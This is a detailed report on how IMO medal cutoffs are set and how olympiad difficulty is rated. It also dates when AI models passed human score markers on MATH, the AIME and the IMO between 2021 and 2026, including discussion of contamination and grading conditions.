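The IMO Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, sets the cutoffs for gold, silver and bronze after the marking, based on how that year's contestants did. A score of 30 out of 42 earned gold in 2024 but silver in 2025.

### How the Jury draws the lines

IMO regulations require gold, silver and bronze medals to be in a ratio of approximately 1:2:3. No more than half of the contestants may receive a medal unless at least two-thirds of the Jury agree. If exactly half receive medals, about a twelfth of all contestants (8.3%) win gold, a sixth win silver and a quarter win bronze.

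The Jury can rarely hit these targets exactly, because it ranks contestants by total score and doesn't break ties. In 2026 there were 666 contestants, so half was 333. The ranks in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* imply that 313 contestants scored 17 or more and another 36 scored exactly 16. The Jury set the bronze cutoff at 16 points, which produced 349 medals, 16 too many. A cutoff of 17 would have produced 20 too few.

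The limit of one half goes back to at least 1984, according to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026). Juries sometimes exceeded it when the distribution of scores made that seem fairer, so the IMO later added "normally" to the rule. In 2015 the IMO introduced the two-thirds requirement, which became permanent in 2017. Since 2015 the Jury has also voted on the numbers of medals without seeing which scores they correspond to, so that leaders are less likely to vote for whatever suits their own teams.

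Despite the stricter rule, more than half of the contestants won a medal in every year from 2023 to 2026, and in 17 of the 41 contests since 1986.

Myers also tested whether simple formulas could reproduce the Jury's decisions. Choosing the possible number of medals closest to half the number of contestants gives the right bronze cutoff in 32 of those 41 years. It fails in 2022, for example, when there were 589 contestants and the Jury awarded 285 medals, although 302 would have been closer to half. So even someone who knows every score can't be sure of the cutoffs until the Jury votes.

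An honourable mention goes to anyone who misses a medal but scores 7 on at least one problem. Unlike the medal cutoffs, the 7-point requirement doesn't depend on how other contestants do.

### Cutoffs from 2024 to 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 609 | 630 | 666 |
| Gold cutoff | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| Silver cutoff | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bronze cutoff | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Gold medals | 58 (9.5%) | 72 (11.4%) | 55 (8.3%) |
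| Silver medals | 123 (20.2%) | 104 (16.5%) | 105 (15.8%) |
| Bronze medals | 145 (23.8%) | 145 (23.0%) | 189 (28.4%) |
| Perfect scores | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The cutoffs and medal counts for 2024 and 2025 come from the IMO's *Results*. For 2026, the cutoffs come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) and the medal counts from Myers. The South China Morning Post reported the single perfect score of 2024, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) gives the number of perfect scores in 2025 and 2026.

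Applying these cutoffs to three scores gives the following medals.

| Score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Silver, one point below gold | Silver, exactly on the cutoff | Silver, one point below gold |
| 30 | Gold | Silver | Gold |
| 35 | Gold | Gold, exactly on the cutoff | Gold |

The same IMO score can earn different medals in different years. *2025 IMO Results* (New Zealand Mathematical Olympiad Committee, 2025) lists a silver medal for a student with 29 points and a bronze for one with 27. The following year, a British student won gold with 29, and 27 was enough for silver.

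A score of 28 earned silver in all three years, partly by coincidence. It would have won gold in 2021, when the gold cutoff was 24, but only bronze in 2022, when silver started at 29. Contestants found the 2021 paper much harder, earning 28% of the available points on average, compared with 48% in 2022. In the most extreme case, 1987, only the 22 contestants with perfect scores won gold.

Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, the score that Google DeepMind (2025) reports for its AI systems at the 2024 contest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) notes that four full solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and puts the requirement at five in the other seven. But contestants can also earn partial credit on other problems, and in 2024 and 2026 four complete solutions were only one point short of gold.

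Two people with the same medal may also have solved different problems. One gold medallist in 2026 got full marks on problem 2 and one point on problem 6, while another got no points on problem 2 and full marks on problem 6.

### The tie at 35 in 2025

In 2025, 26 contestants scored more than 35 and 46 scored exactly 35, according to the ranks and medal counts published by the IMO. The Jury awarded 321 medals in all, so a 1:2:3 ratio of gold to silver to bronze would have meant 53 or 54 golds. The cutoff of 35 produced 72 golds, about 18 too many, but a cutoff of 36 would have produced only 26, about 27 too few. As a result, 11.4% of contestants won gold, the highest share since 1981.

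The 2025 paper's unusual mix of problems probably explains why so many people had the same score. Five of the six problems were easy or medium by IMO standards, and the last was among the hardest ever set. A strong contestant could solve the first five and make no progress on the sixth. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows this pattern in the British team, where all three gold medallists got full marks on the first five problems and nobody scored a point on the sixth.

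The silver cutoff was a closer decision. The target for gold and silver medals combined was about 160, but 29 contestants had scored exactly 28, so the Jury had to choose between awarding 147 and 176. Two of the formulas that Myers tested would have given 147, leaving everyone on 28 points with bronze.

Because of the tie, "gold medal level" covers a wide range of ranks in 2025. A score of 35 put a contestant in joint 27th place, but 72 people, or 11% of the field, scored 35 or more. In 2026, the IMO's published ranks put a score of 32 in 28th place, so at most 27 people, or 4% of the field, scored 35 or more. The number of contestants who matched or beat a score is therefore more informative than the medal colour.

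### One ladder from the AIME to the IMO

Medal cutoffs partly adjust for the difficulty of the year's paper, but they can't be used to compare the difficulty of an IMO problem with that of an AIME problem. Two informal scales allow that comparison.

The scale in AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* runs from 1, for early AMC questions, to 10, for problems that are usually too hard even for the IMO. It covers dozens of contests but mostly rates groups of problems, such as the last three on the AIME, and doesn't distinguish between different years' papers.

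The Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS) is the work of Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team, who rates individual problems from the IMO, the USAMO and a few other contests. Ratings go up in steps of 5. As Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, defines them:

- **5** is the easiest problem that could appear at the IMO.
- **25** is a medium problem, and the lowest rating at which members of the top teams might struggle.
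- **40** is too hard for the middle problem of the day, and no country should get full marks on it.
- **50** is the hardest a problem can be and still be usable in an important timed exam. Perhaps fewer than five contestants would solve it.

The scale continues to 60, for problems that a high school student couldn't solve in four and a half hours.

Epoch AI combined the two scales into one ladder:

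| Level | Problems |
|---|---|
| 2 | AIME 1 to 3 |
| 3 | AIME 4 to 6 |
| 4 | AIME 7 to 10 |
| 5 | AIME 11 to 13 |
| 6 | AIME 14 and 15 |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO problems with MOHS ratings of 5 to 15 |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO problems with MOHS ratings of 20 to 35 |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO problems with MOHS ratings of 40 to 50 |

Each day of the IMO normally has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order. The 2024 problems fit this pattern, with difficulty levels of 7, 8 and 9 on both days. In 2025 the levels were 7, 8 and 8 on the first day and 7, 7 and 9 on the second.

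Problem 7 of the 2017 AIME II, from the middle of the exam, shows the kind of work required below IMO level. The task is to find how many integers *k* from −500 to 500 give the equation log(*kx*) = 2 log(*x* + 2) exactly one real solution. Removing the logarithms gives *x*² + (4 − *k*)*x* + 4 = 0, where *x* must be greater than −2.

If *k* is negative, both roots are negative and their product is 4, so one lies between −2 and 0 and the other is below −2. Only the root above −2 counts, so each of the 500 negative values gives one solution. If *k* is positive, there are no real roots when *k* is below 8, one when *k* is 8, and two when *k* is above 8. At *k* = 0 the left side is undefined. The answer is therefore 500 + 1 = 501. The method is standard, and the main risk is forgetting a restriction on *x*.

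Problem 3 of the 2018 IMO, which ranks near the top in difficulty, is nearly as short to state. Numbers form a triangle with 2,018 rows, and each number above the bottom row is the difference between the two below it, ignoring the sign. Contestants must decide whether the triangle can contain every whole number from 1 to 1 + 2 + … + 2018. It cannot, but no standard method leads to a proof.

### How far to trust the ratings

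Both scales are expert judgements, not statistical estimates based on contestants' performance. The AoPS Wiki describes its ratings as approximate, and they aren't entirely consistent. Its summary puts the first three AIME problems at level 2, while its detailed list puts the first five at 3 to 3.5. The summary also rates the easiest IMO problems 6, the same as the last three AIME problems. Epoch AI's ladder has no such overlap, so it makes the AIME and the IMO look more clearly separated in difficulty than they are.

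The AoPS Wiki's scale and Chen's agree well on the order of IMO problems. The wiki uses six IMO problems as examples of its levels from 7 to 10. From the lowest wiki level to the highest, Chen rates these problems 15, 30, 35, 40, 40 and 50. This is only weak confirmation, since contributors to the wiki may have known Chen's ratings.

Contest results can be a misleading measure of difficulty, although they seem more objective than Chen's ratings. In 2017 the average score was 2.3 out of 7 on problem 2 and 0.04 on problem 3, yet Chen rates both problems 40 for difficulty. The marking scheme for problem 2 gave generous partial credit. Problem 2 also took up so much time that few contestants seriously attempted problem 3, which many of Chen's students solved when they tried it separately.

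Chen's ratings roughly track the medal cutoffs. From 2015 to 2024, the sum of a paper's six ratings was highest in 2017 and 2021, at 175, and those years had the two lowest gold cutoffs (25 and 24). But the 2015 and 2023 papers both total 150, and their gold cutoffs were 26 and 32. The sum is a crude measure, because the steps on the scale may not be equal and the strength of the field changes, but a six-point difference in the cutoff is enough to change which medal a score earns.

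Chen now regrets publishing the scale. *MOHS was a mistake* (Chen, 2024) explains that it led students to argue endlessly about ratings, and that their confident predictions of how many people had solved a problem were often far off. Chen blames ego for most of this and still thinks the scale is fine as a rough filter for choosing practice problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on the scale, accepting that the ratings are subjective but considering them about as close to an authoritative opinion as one can get.

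The larger limitation for comparisons with AI is that the ratings describe difficulty for well-trained students. Problems can be hard for a model for different reasons, so a model that solves a problem rated 40 won't necessarily solve every problem rated 25.

### Whom a medal represents

An IMO medallist is a school student who has won a place on a national team and has usually trained for this kind of exam. The training matters a lot. Chen quotes the olympiad trainer Arthur Engel's observation that an impossible problem can become trivial for a student who has solved a related one.

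Each country can send at most six contestants, whatever its population, so the contestants are not simply the world's 600 or so best young mathematicians. In 2026 all six members of the top-ranked team won gold, and the lowest scorer came 28th. The students who narrowly missed selection for that team would probably have won medals too. In 2025, 177 of the 630 contestants received neither a medal nor an honourable mention, which means they didn't get full marks on any problem.

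An IMO percentile is harder to interpret than an AIME percentile, which converts to a rough rank among AMC entrants. IMO contestants come from more than a hundred selection systems of very different strength, so finishing in the top 8% doesn't correspond to any known share of the world's students.

The field has also grown, from 308 contestants in 1990 to 666 in 2026, which MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) describes as a record. The number of medals grows with the field, so the number of golds rose from 23 to 55 over the same period. If newer teams are weaker on average, a gold medal now represents a somewhat lower standard than it did in 1990, although better training may have offset this.

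Human mathematical ability extends beyond what a gold medal measures. Epoch AI judges that the easiest problem of each day may be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while the hardest is sometimes very difficult even for a professional mathematician. Many professionals might well fail to win gold under exam conditions, since they don't practise solving three unfamiliar problems in four and a half hours. Their work requires other skills, such as choosing a worthwhile question, learning what others have done and staying with a problem for months or years.

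Success at the IMO is associated with success in research. At least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had won an IMO medal in their youth. But they received the Fields Medal for work done years later, on problems that nobody had solved before. The IMO can't measure ability at that level, and it can't measure the full ability of the best teenagers either. Seven contestants scored the maximum of 42 in 2026, and their scores don't show how much harder a problem any of them could have solved.

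## Dating when models passed the MATH and AIME markers

On MATH, the best models went from scoring below the lowest of the six human scores to matching the highest in about two years. On the AIME, they went from far below the median student to the top 1% in about nine months. Both tests are marked automatically, so there is little dispute about the grading, but the dates can still move by months depending on which results count.

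### What counts as passing

The number of attempts often makes the biggest difference to the date. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of Google's general language model PaLM trained further on research papers and on web pages containing mathematics. Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with one attempt at each problem and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, so it passed the PhD student's 40% only with the majority vote.

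Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets about 7% of the votes, and the right one nearly always wins.

The first model to pass 40% with one attempt per problem was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Zhong and colleagues found that it solved 47.7% of the 1,000 MATH problems they tested it on. A model using voting had passed 40% almost nine months earlier, in June 2022. The March 2023 date is the fairer comparison with the student, who submitted one set of answers.

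Companies also announce scores for models that nobody outside can use yet. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that a model called o1 averaged 74.4%, or 11.1 out of 15, on that year's AIME papers with a single attempt per problem. That day the company released only an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6%, and a smaller one, o1-mini, which scored about 70%. It released the full o1 in December. The date when a model passed 11 out of 15 is therefore September if dated by announcement and December if dated by release.

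Access to code changes what the AIME tests. xAI reported higher AIME scores for its model Grok 4 when the model could run Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* recommends disregarding those scores, because the exam's problems are meant to be solved by hand. One problem from 2025 asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers, none above 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count the triples, but a student has to work out how cubes behave when divided by powers of 3. At the time, no model had solved the problem without code. The crossings below exclude scores that relied on code.

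The choice of test problems matters most when a score is close to a marker. Some developers use all 5,000 MATH test problems, while others, including OpenAI for o1, use a subset of 500. At a score of 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.8 points either way with 5,000 problems and 2.6 points with 500. A model that gets 91% on the subset could easily score below 90% on the full set.

The wording of a prompt can change a score. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Google's own figures, and traced the problem to the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt. OpenAI reported a MATH score of 76.6% for GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024, but 60.3% in the o1 announcement four months later. A poor setup makes a model look weaker than it is, so such errors tend to make models appear to pass a marker later than they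 did.

### MATH from 2021 to 2024

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in March 2021, their best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Fifteen months later, Minerva, a model by Lewkowycz and colleagues, reached 50.3%. Progress was probably less sudden than those two scores suggest, because other models had improved too. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, scored 19.1% with one attempt.

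The next human scores to pass were those of the three students in the middle, at 65%, 70% and 75%. *AI forecasting two years in* gives the record at the end of June 2023 as 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had reached the month before by majority vote. That beat only the student who scored 65%. The same team also trained a second model to check solutions step by step. When this model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the score rose to 78.2%, above all three students.

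A model passed the 75% marker with one attempt in May 2024, when Google reported a score of 80.6% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had specialised for mathematics. GPT-4o also passed it that month if OpenAI's launch figure of 76.6% is right, but not if the later figure of 60.3% is the better one.

Google and OpenAI can each claim the first score above 90% on MATH. Google's specialised model reached 91.1% in May 2024 when it generated 256 solutions to each problem and a scoring model chose one. OpenAI's o1, a general model, scored 94.8% with a single attempt in September 2024. The smaller o1-mini, which the public could use immediately, scored 90.0%, the same as the IMO medallist.

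| Marker | Many attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Minerva, 50.3%, June 2022 | GPT-4, 47.7%, March 2023 |
| 75% | Lightman and colleagues' system, 78.2%, May 2023 | GPT-4o, 76.6%, May 2024 |
| 90% | Specialised Gemini 1.5 Pro, 91.1%, May 2024 | o1, 94.8%, September 2024 |

Models took 23 months to go from 40% to 90% on MATH with many attempts per problem, and 18 months with one. Measuring from Minerva to o1 gives 27 months because it compares a score that used voting with one that didn't.

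The two steps took 11 and 12 months with many attempts, and 14 and 4 months with one. What counted as one attempt changed over this period, so the apparent sharp acceleration in the one-attempt times may be misleading. Minerva could write at most 512 tokens per solution, while OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length, notice its mistakes and try another approach before answering. A single attempt by o1 therefore includes some of the searching that earlier systems did by sampling many solutions.

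These gaps also depend on the PhD student's true level, which is uncertain. If it was 25%, Minerva passed it with one attempt in June 2022. If it was 60%, even GPT-4 scored below it, and the single-attempt gap would be several months shorter than 18 months.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of MATH's creators, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score for each of the next four years. The prizes came to $5,000 per question.

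| By 30 June | Forecast in 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

By June 2022 the best score was already within two points of the forecast for 2025. Steinhardt had thought that forecast too optimistic in 2021, and was unsure whether even the top end of a personal forecast would have included 50%. The size of the 2022 miss was partly due to luck, since Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecast came due, but that doesn't explain the later misses.

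The contest's software limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express, which may have made them look overconfident. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for forecasts without that limit. For 2026, the group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%.

The only published results available to the forecasters came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. They had also estimated, from the models' slow improvement with size, that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Minerva passed 40% with 540 billion parameters.

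Minerva differed from the earlier models in being larger than GPT-3, training on far more mathematics, and writing out its working after seeing four worked examples. Voting accounts for about 17 of the 38 points by which Minerva beat the forecast for 2022. Without voting, its score of 33.6% would still have beaten the forecast by 21 points, so most of the gap came from the model itself.

Forecasts made after Minerva's result were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt made a new forecast for June 2023, and the actual result, 69.6%, was slightly below the middle of it. The 2021 trend was a bad guide because the methods were about to change. After they changed, a year's progress was fairly predictable.

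In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best result by the start of 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, which matches o1's score and is 43 points above what Steinhardt's forecasters had expected for mid-2025. The Metaculus community's final forecast was 95%, but this shows little foresight because o1's score had been public for more than three months when the question closed.

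### The AIME from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o is a useful starting point for the AIME because several groups tested it. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gives GPT-4o 12% on the 2024 papers, or 1.8 out of 15, although the appendix lists 9.3% for one attempt and 13.4% for a vote over 64 attempts. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.7% on the 2025 papers. Vals AI's *AIME* gives 14.0% and 11.9% for two later versions of GPT-4o on the 2024 and 2025 papers combined. All of these scores are far below the 2024 median for students, which was 5 out of 15, or 33%.

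Four months after GPT-4o's release, o1-preview and o1-mini both passed the AIME median. o1-preview scored 44.6%, or 6.7 out of 15. Epoch AI lists o1-mini as the best model on the AIME when it came out.

Balunovic and colleagues give a score of 84.4%, or 12.7 out of 15, for the top 1% of students on the 2025 AIME papers. They gave each model four attempts at each of the 30 problems and averaged the results. o1, with its reasoning length set to medium, fell just short at 81.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high, was the first to pass, with 86.7%. OpenAI had released it on 31 January 2025, days before students sat the exam.

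o3-mini passed the human line narrowly, and the 95% interval around its score is 6.1 points either way, so it may have been lucky. It also beat the top 1% at the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest for high school students, by 67.5% to 66.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 91.7% on the AIME, and its whole interval is above the human line. The best estimate for when models passed that line is therefore the end of January, with April as a more conservative date.

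The number of attempts can again change the date. In September 2024, o1 reached 13.9 out of 15 when a scoring model chose among 1,000 answers. By that score, models passed the median and probably the top 1% on the same day. OpenAI's claim that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the country is also based on the 13.9, not the 11.1 it averaged with one attempt.

If "near-perfect" means 95%, GPT-5 was the first model to reach it in the tests by Balunovic and colleagues. In August 2025, on its high setting, it scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME papers, with 114 correct answers in 120 attempts. Epoch AI, using results from the same project, found that it solved the last two problems on each paper only 69% of the time. That is five wrong answers in 16 attempts, so five of its six errors were on the hardest problems.

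OpenAI had reported a higher score, 96.7% for o3, in December 2024. That was on the 2024 AIME papers, which had been public for about ten months. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 89.2% on the 2025 papers, so the December result is a weak basis for dating when models passed the AIME marker.

| Level | Score needed | First model to pass with one attempt | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
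| Median AIME student | 33% (2024 papers) | o1-preview, 44.6%, and o1-mini, about 70% | September 2024 | |
| Top 1% of AIME students | 84.4% (2025 papers) | o3-mini, 86.7% | January 2025 | Between 4 and 5 months |
| Near-perfect | 95% (2025 papers) | GPT-5, 95.0% | August 2025 | 6 months |

Since then, the remaining errors have almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 scores 99.0% on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*. Vals AI's best result on the 2024 and 2025 papers is 98.13%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, or nine wrong answers in 480 attempts. On the 2026 papers, Dekoninck and colleagues report 97% for GPT-5.5. They have since retired the AIME as a test of leading models, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

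Models took only a little longer to do well on harder final-answer problems. In August 2025 Dekoninck and colleagues collected 12 problems from that year's contests that GPT-5 and three other leading models had failed on every attempt. By 2026 the best score was 80%, though the problems had been public for some time by then.

### Whether the crossings hold on new problems

The MathArena project, based at ETH Zurich, tries to avoid contamination by running models on new contests within hours or days of the event. A model released before the contest can't have trained on its problems.

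Balunovic and colleagues also used models' scores on the 2025 AIME to check their scores on the 2024 AIME, using student results to adjust for the difference in difficulty. The median student score, for example, was 5 out of 15 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, so a model that scores 40% on the 2025 AIME should score about 33% on the 2024 AIME. If it scores 50% in 2024 instead, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 17 points.

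Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 papers than this method predicts, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher. Contamination is a more likely explanation than the 2024 problems happening to suit language models, because the excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest that is less likely to turn up in training data. Developers could also have inflated the scores without training on the problems, by using the 2024 AIME to choose between versions of a model.

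An effect this large means o1-preview may not have passed the median. Taking 10 to 20 points off its 44.6% leaves 25% to 35%, around the median of 33%. The September 2024 date still holds, because o1-mini came out on the same day and would still have been well above the median after the same deduction. Results on newer problems also support the date. On the 2025 AIME, held about two months after o1's release, o1 scored twice the median. On HMMT 2025, models from before September 2024 scored below 10%.

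The date when models passed the top 1% is already based on newly released exams, but these can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet and found close matches for 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. For example, the first problem depends on finding the number bases *b* for which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, and someone had asked almost the same question on Quora. A strong model would probably solve most of the eight without having seen them. In the worst case, o3-mini solved all eight only from memory, and counting them as wrong would lower its score from 86.7% to 60%. That is still well above the median of 40%, but far below the top 1%.

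GPT-5 appeared six months after the 2025 exam, so its near-perfect score needs support from results on the 2026 exam. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I*, a page that collects published results, listed six models with scores from 90.6% to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had the highest score, equivalent to 14 out of 15.

Vals AI tested the same six models on the 2024 and 2025 papers. They averaged 92.9% on those papers and 92.5% on the new one. Individual models' scores differed by up to eight points, partly because the two sets of tests used different methods. Still, by early 2026 leading models no longer seem to have had much of an advantage on old papers. These scores are just short of 95%, so the best of the six was about one problem from perfect on a paper that its developers couldn't have seen.

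MATH has no new edition each year, and its test problems have circulated more widely than most. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 into their training data, leaving the 500-problem subset, and later published solutions to many of those they moved. Any model trained on these has seen a large part of the original test. The 90% crossing still looks valid, because AIME problems are among the hardest in MATH, and a model that solves four out of five new ones, as o1 did, should solve nine out of ten across the whole dataset. The AIME can't provide the same check for the 40% crossing, since even GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4 or Minerva, solved only about one AIME problem in eight.

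## Dating when AI systems passed the IMO medal cutoffs

AI systems reached a silver-medal score on the IMO problems of July 2024, a gold-medal score in July 2025 and a perfect score in July 2026. These dates are evenly spaced because the IMO sets new problems only once a year. A system that became good enough in August could not be tested on IMO problems that were certain to be new until the following July. If no system could have won silver in July 2023 or gold in July 2024, the true gap between when systems became capable of silver and of gold could be anything from almost nothing to almost two years.

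| Level | First systems to reach it | Score | Contest | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and silver | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 (silver cutoff 22) | July 2024 | People translated the problems; up to three days of computing |
| Gold | Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model | 35 (gold cutoff 35) | July 2025 | Original wording; 4.5 hours per session |
| Perfect score | Systems from Xiaohongshu and Huawei | 42 | July 2026 | Problems supplied after the students' exam; fixed time limit |

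### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind ran two systems on the 2024 problems. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports four complete solutions, worth 28 points. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, in algebra and number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, in geometry.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning algorithm that Google DeepMind had earlier applied to chess, shogi and Go, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer* explains. It learned in a loop:

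1. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a chain of steps that would prove or disprove each statement, much as a chess program searches through moves.
3. Lean checked the result, and every proof that passed became training data for the next round.
4. During the contest, AlphaProof also made up variations on the problem it was working on and trained on those until it found a full proof.

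In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model generates extra points and lines to add to the diagram, and a program that applies fixed rules of geometry works out everything that follows. If the required statement isn't among the results, the language model generates different additions. The system solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the IMO's scoring rules. They had less to judge than usual because Lean had already checked AlphaProof's steps.

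The test conditions differed greatly from those of the exam. Experts translated each problem into formal language by hand, which takes skill, because a careless translation can make a problem easier or turn it into a different one. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems therefore passed the medal cutoff in July 2024 only with human translators and extra time. The first documented silver-level score within the students' time limit came a year later.

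A formal prover is also unlikely to earn partial credit, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. The one point these systems needed for gold was therefore harder for them to get than for a student.

The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics. In problem 5, a snail must cross a large grid with hidden monsters, and the task is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of succeeding, which is three. AlphaProof failed to solve this problem but solved problem 6, which Epoch AI rates one level harder and only five students solved.

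### Good answers and bad proofs

General language models were much worse at proofs in early 2025 than one would have expected from their AIME scores. OpenAI's o3-mini had passed the top 1% of AIME students in January. In March, the MathArena project gave it and several other models the new USAMO problems, and human judges awarded each less than 5% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released a few days after the exam, earned about 25%.

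USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, but that doesn't account for such low scores. An answer guessed from a pattern earns the full point on the AIME but very little on a proof problem. For example, MathArena's marking scheme for one 2025 IMO problem gave one point out of seven for a construction that achieves the right answer, and the other six for proving that no construction does better.

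Models seem to have been closer to writing good proofs than these scores implied. Epoch AI judged at the time that o3-mini had much of what it needed to solve several USAMO problems, including one that Evan Chen rates 30, or medium-hard. In May, Google announced that its experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved that problem.

Proof scores also depend on how the grader handles incomplete work. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces instructions for an automatic grader. A complete, rigorous proof earns 7, a sound one with a minor slip or small gap earns 6, and substantial progress of a kind named in the marking guidelines earns 1. The instructions describe nothing between 1 and 6, a range that human coordinators at the IMO do use. They gave three members of the 2026 American team 4 points on problem 3 and two of them 5 points on problem 5. A grader following the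 automatic scheme would have to raise each of those scores to 6 or lower it to 1, and a few such decisions can change a medal.

### Gold in 2025

Google's 2025 result came from an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several approaches in parallel and combines them. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that the system worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English and stayed within the 4.5-hour limit. It solved the first five problems completely and scored zero on the sixth, for a total of 35 points.

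IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as students' proofs. The IMO confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system that produced them. Readers therefore have to rely on Google's statements about the time limit and the absence of human help.

An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 on the same five problems. OpenAI arranged the marking itself. *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, records that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The company posted the proofs online, where anyone could check them.

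The choice of grader mattered more than usual because both systems scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff. A strict coordinator who took one point off any of a system's five proofs would have lowered its score to silver. Epoch AI found no logical gaps in the proofs, although OpenAI's are written in an oddly clipped style.

In 2025 the IMO formally coordinated with AI developers for the first time and asked them to publish their results on 28 July, according to The Express Tribune. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google followed on 21 July. Someone who appears to have been a coordinator complained online that company representatives had carried laptops around the closing party, asking for scripts to be marked on the spot, without the usual discussion among coordinators and team leaders. The complaint doesn't cast much doubt on the scores, since complete proofs are the easiest to mark.

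Google's system was more specialized for the IMO than OpenAI's. Google trained its version of Gemini further on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general advice about the IMO to its instructions. OpenAI's Noam Brown said, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that the company's model was not built for the IMO.

Publicly available models at the time fell short of bronze. MathArena tested them on the same problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 13 points, against a bronze cutoff of 19. xAI's Grok 4 scored 5 points (11.9%). The tests were generous, since the model wrote 32 solutions for each submission and chose the best by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament.

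A UCLA professor reported soon afterwards that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve all five problems without further training if a program made it check and revise its work. The first version of that experiment added hints to two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction, so it doesn't show that the public model could have won gold unaided.

### Epoch AI's case against the 2025 result

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the gold medals gave little information about progress because of an unlucky mix of problems. By Chen's difficulty ratings, the five problems that the systems solved were between 5 and 25, and the sixth was 50. Only one earlier IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. The results showed only that the limit of the systems' ability lay somewhere in the very wide range between medium and extremely hard problems.

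Other systems had already solved problems at least as hard as those five. In May, Deep Think had solved the USAMO problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the hardest of the five in at least one of four submissions. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results couldn't show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

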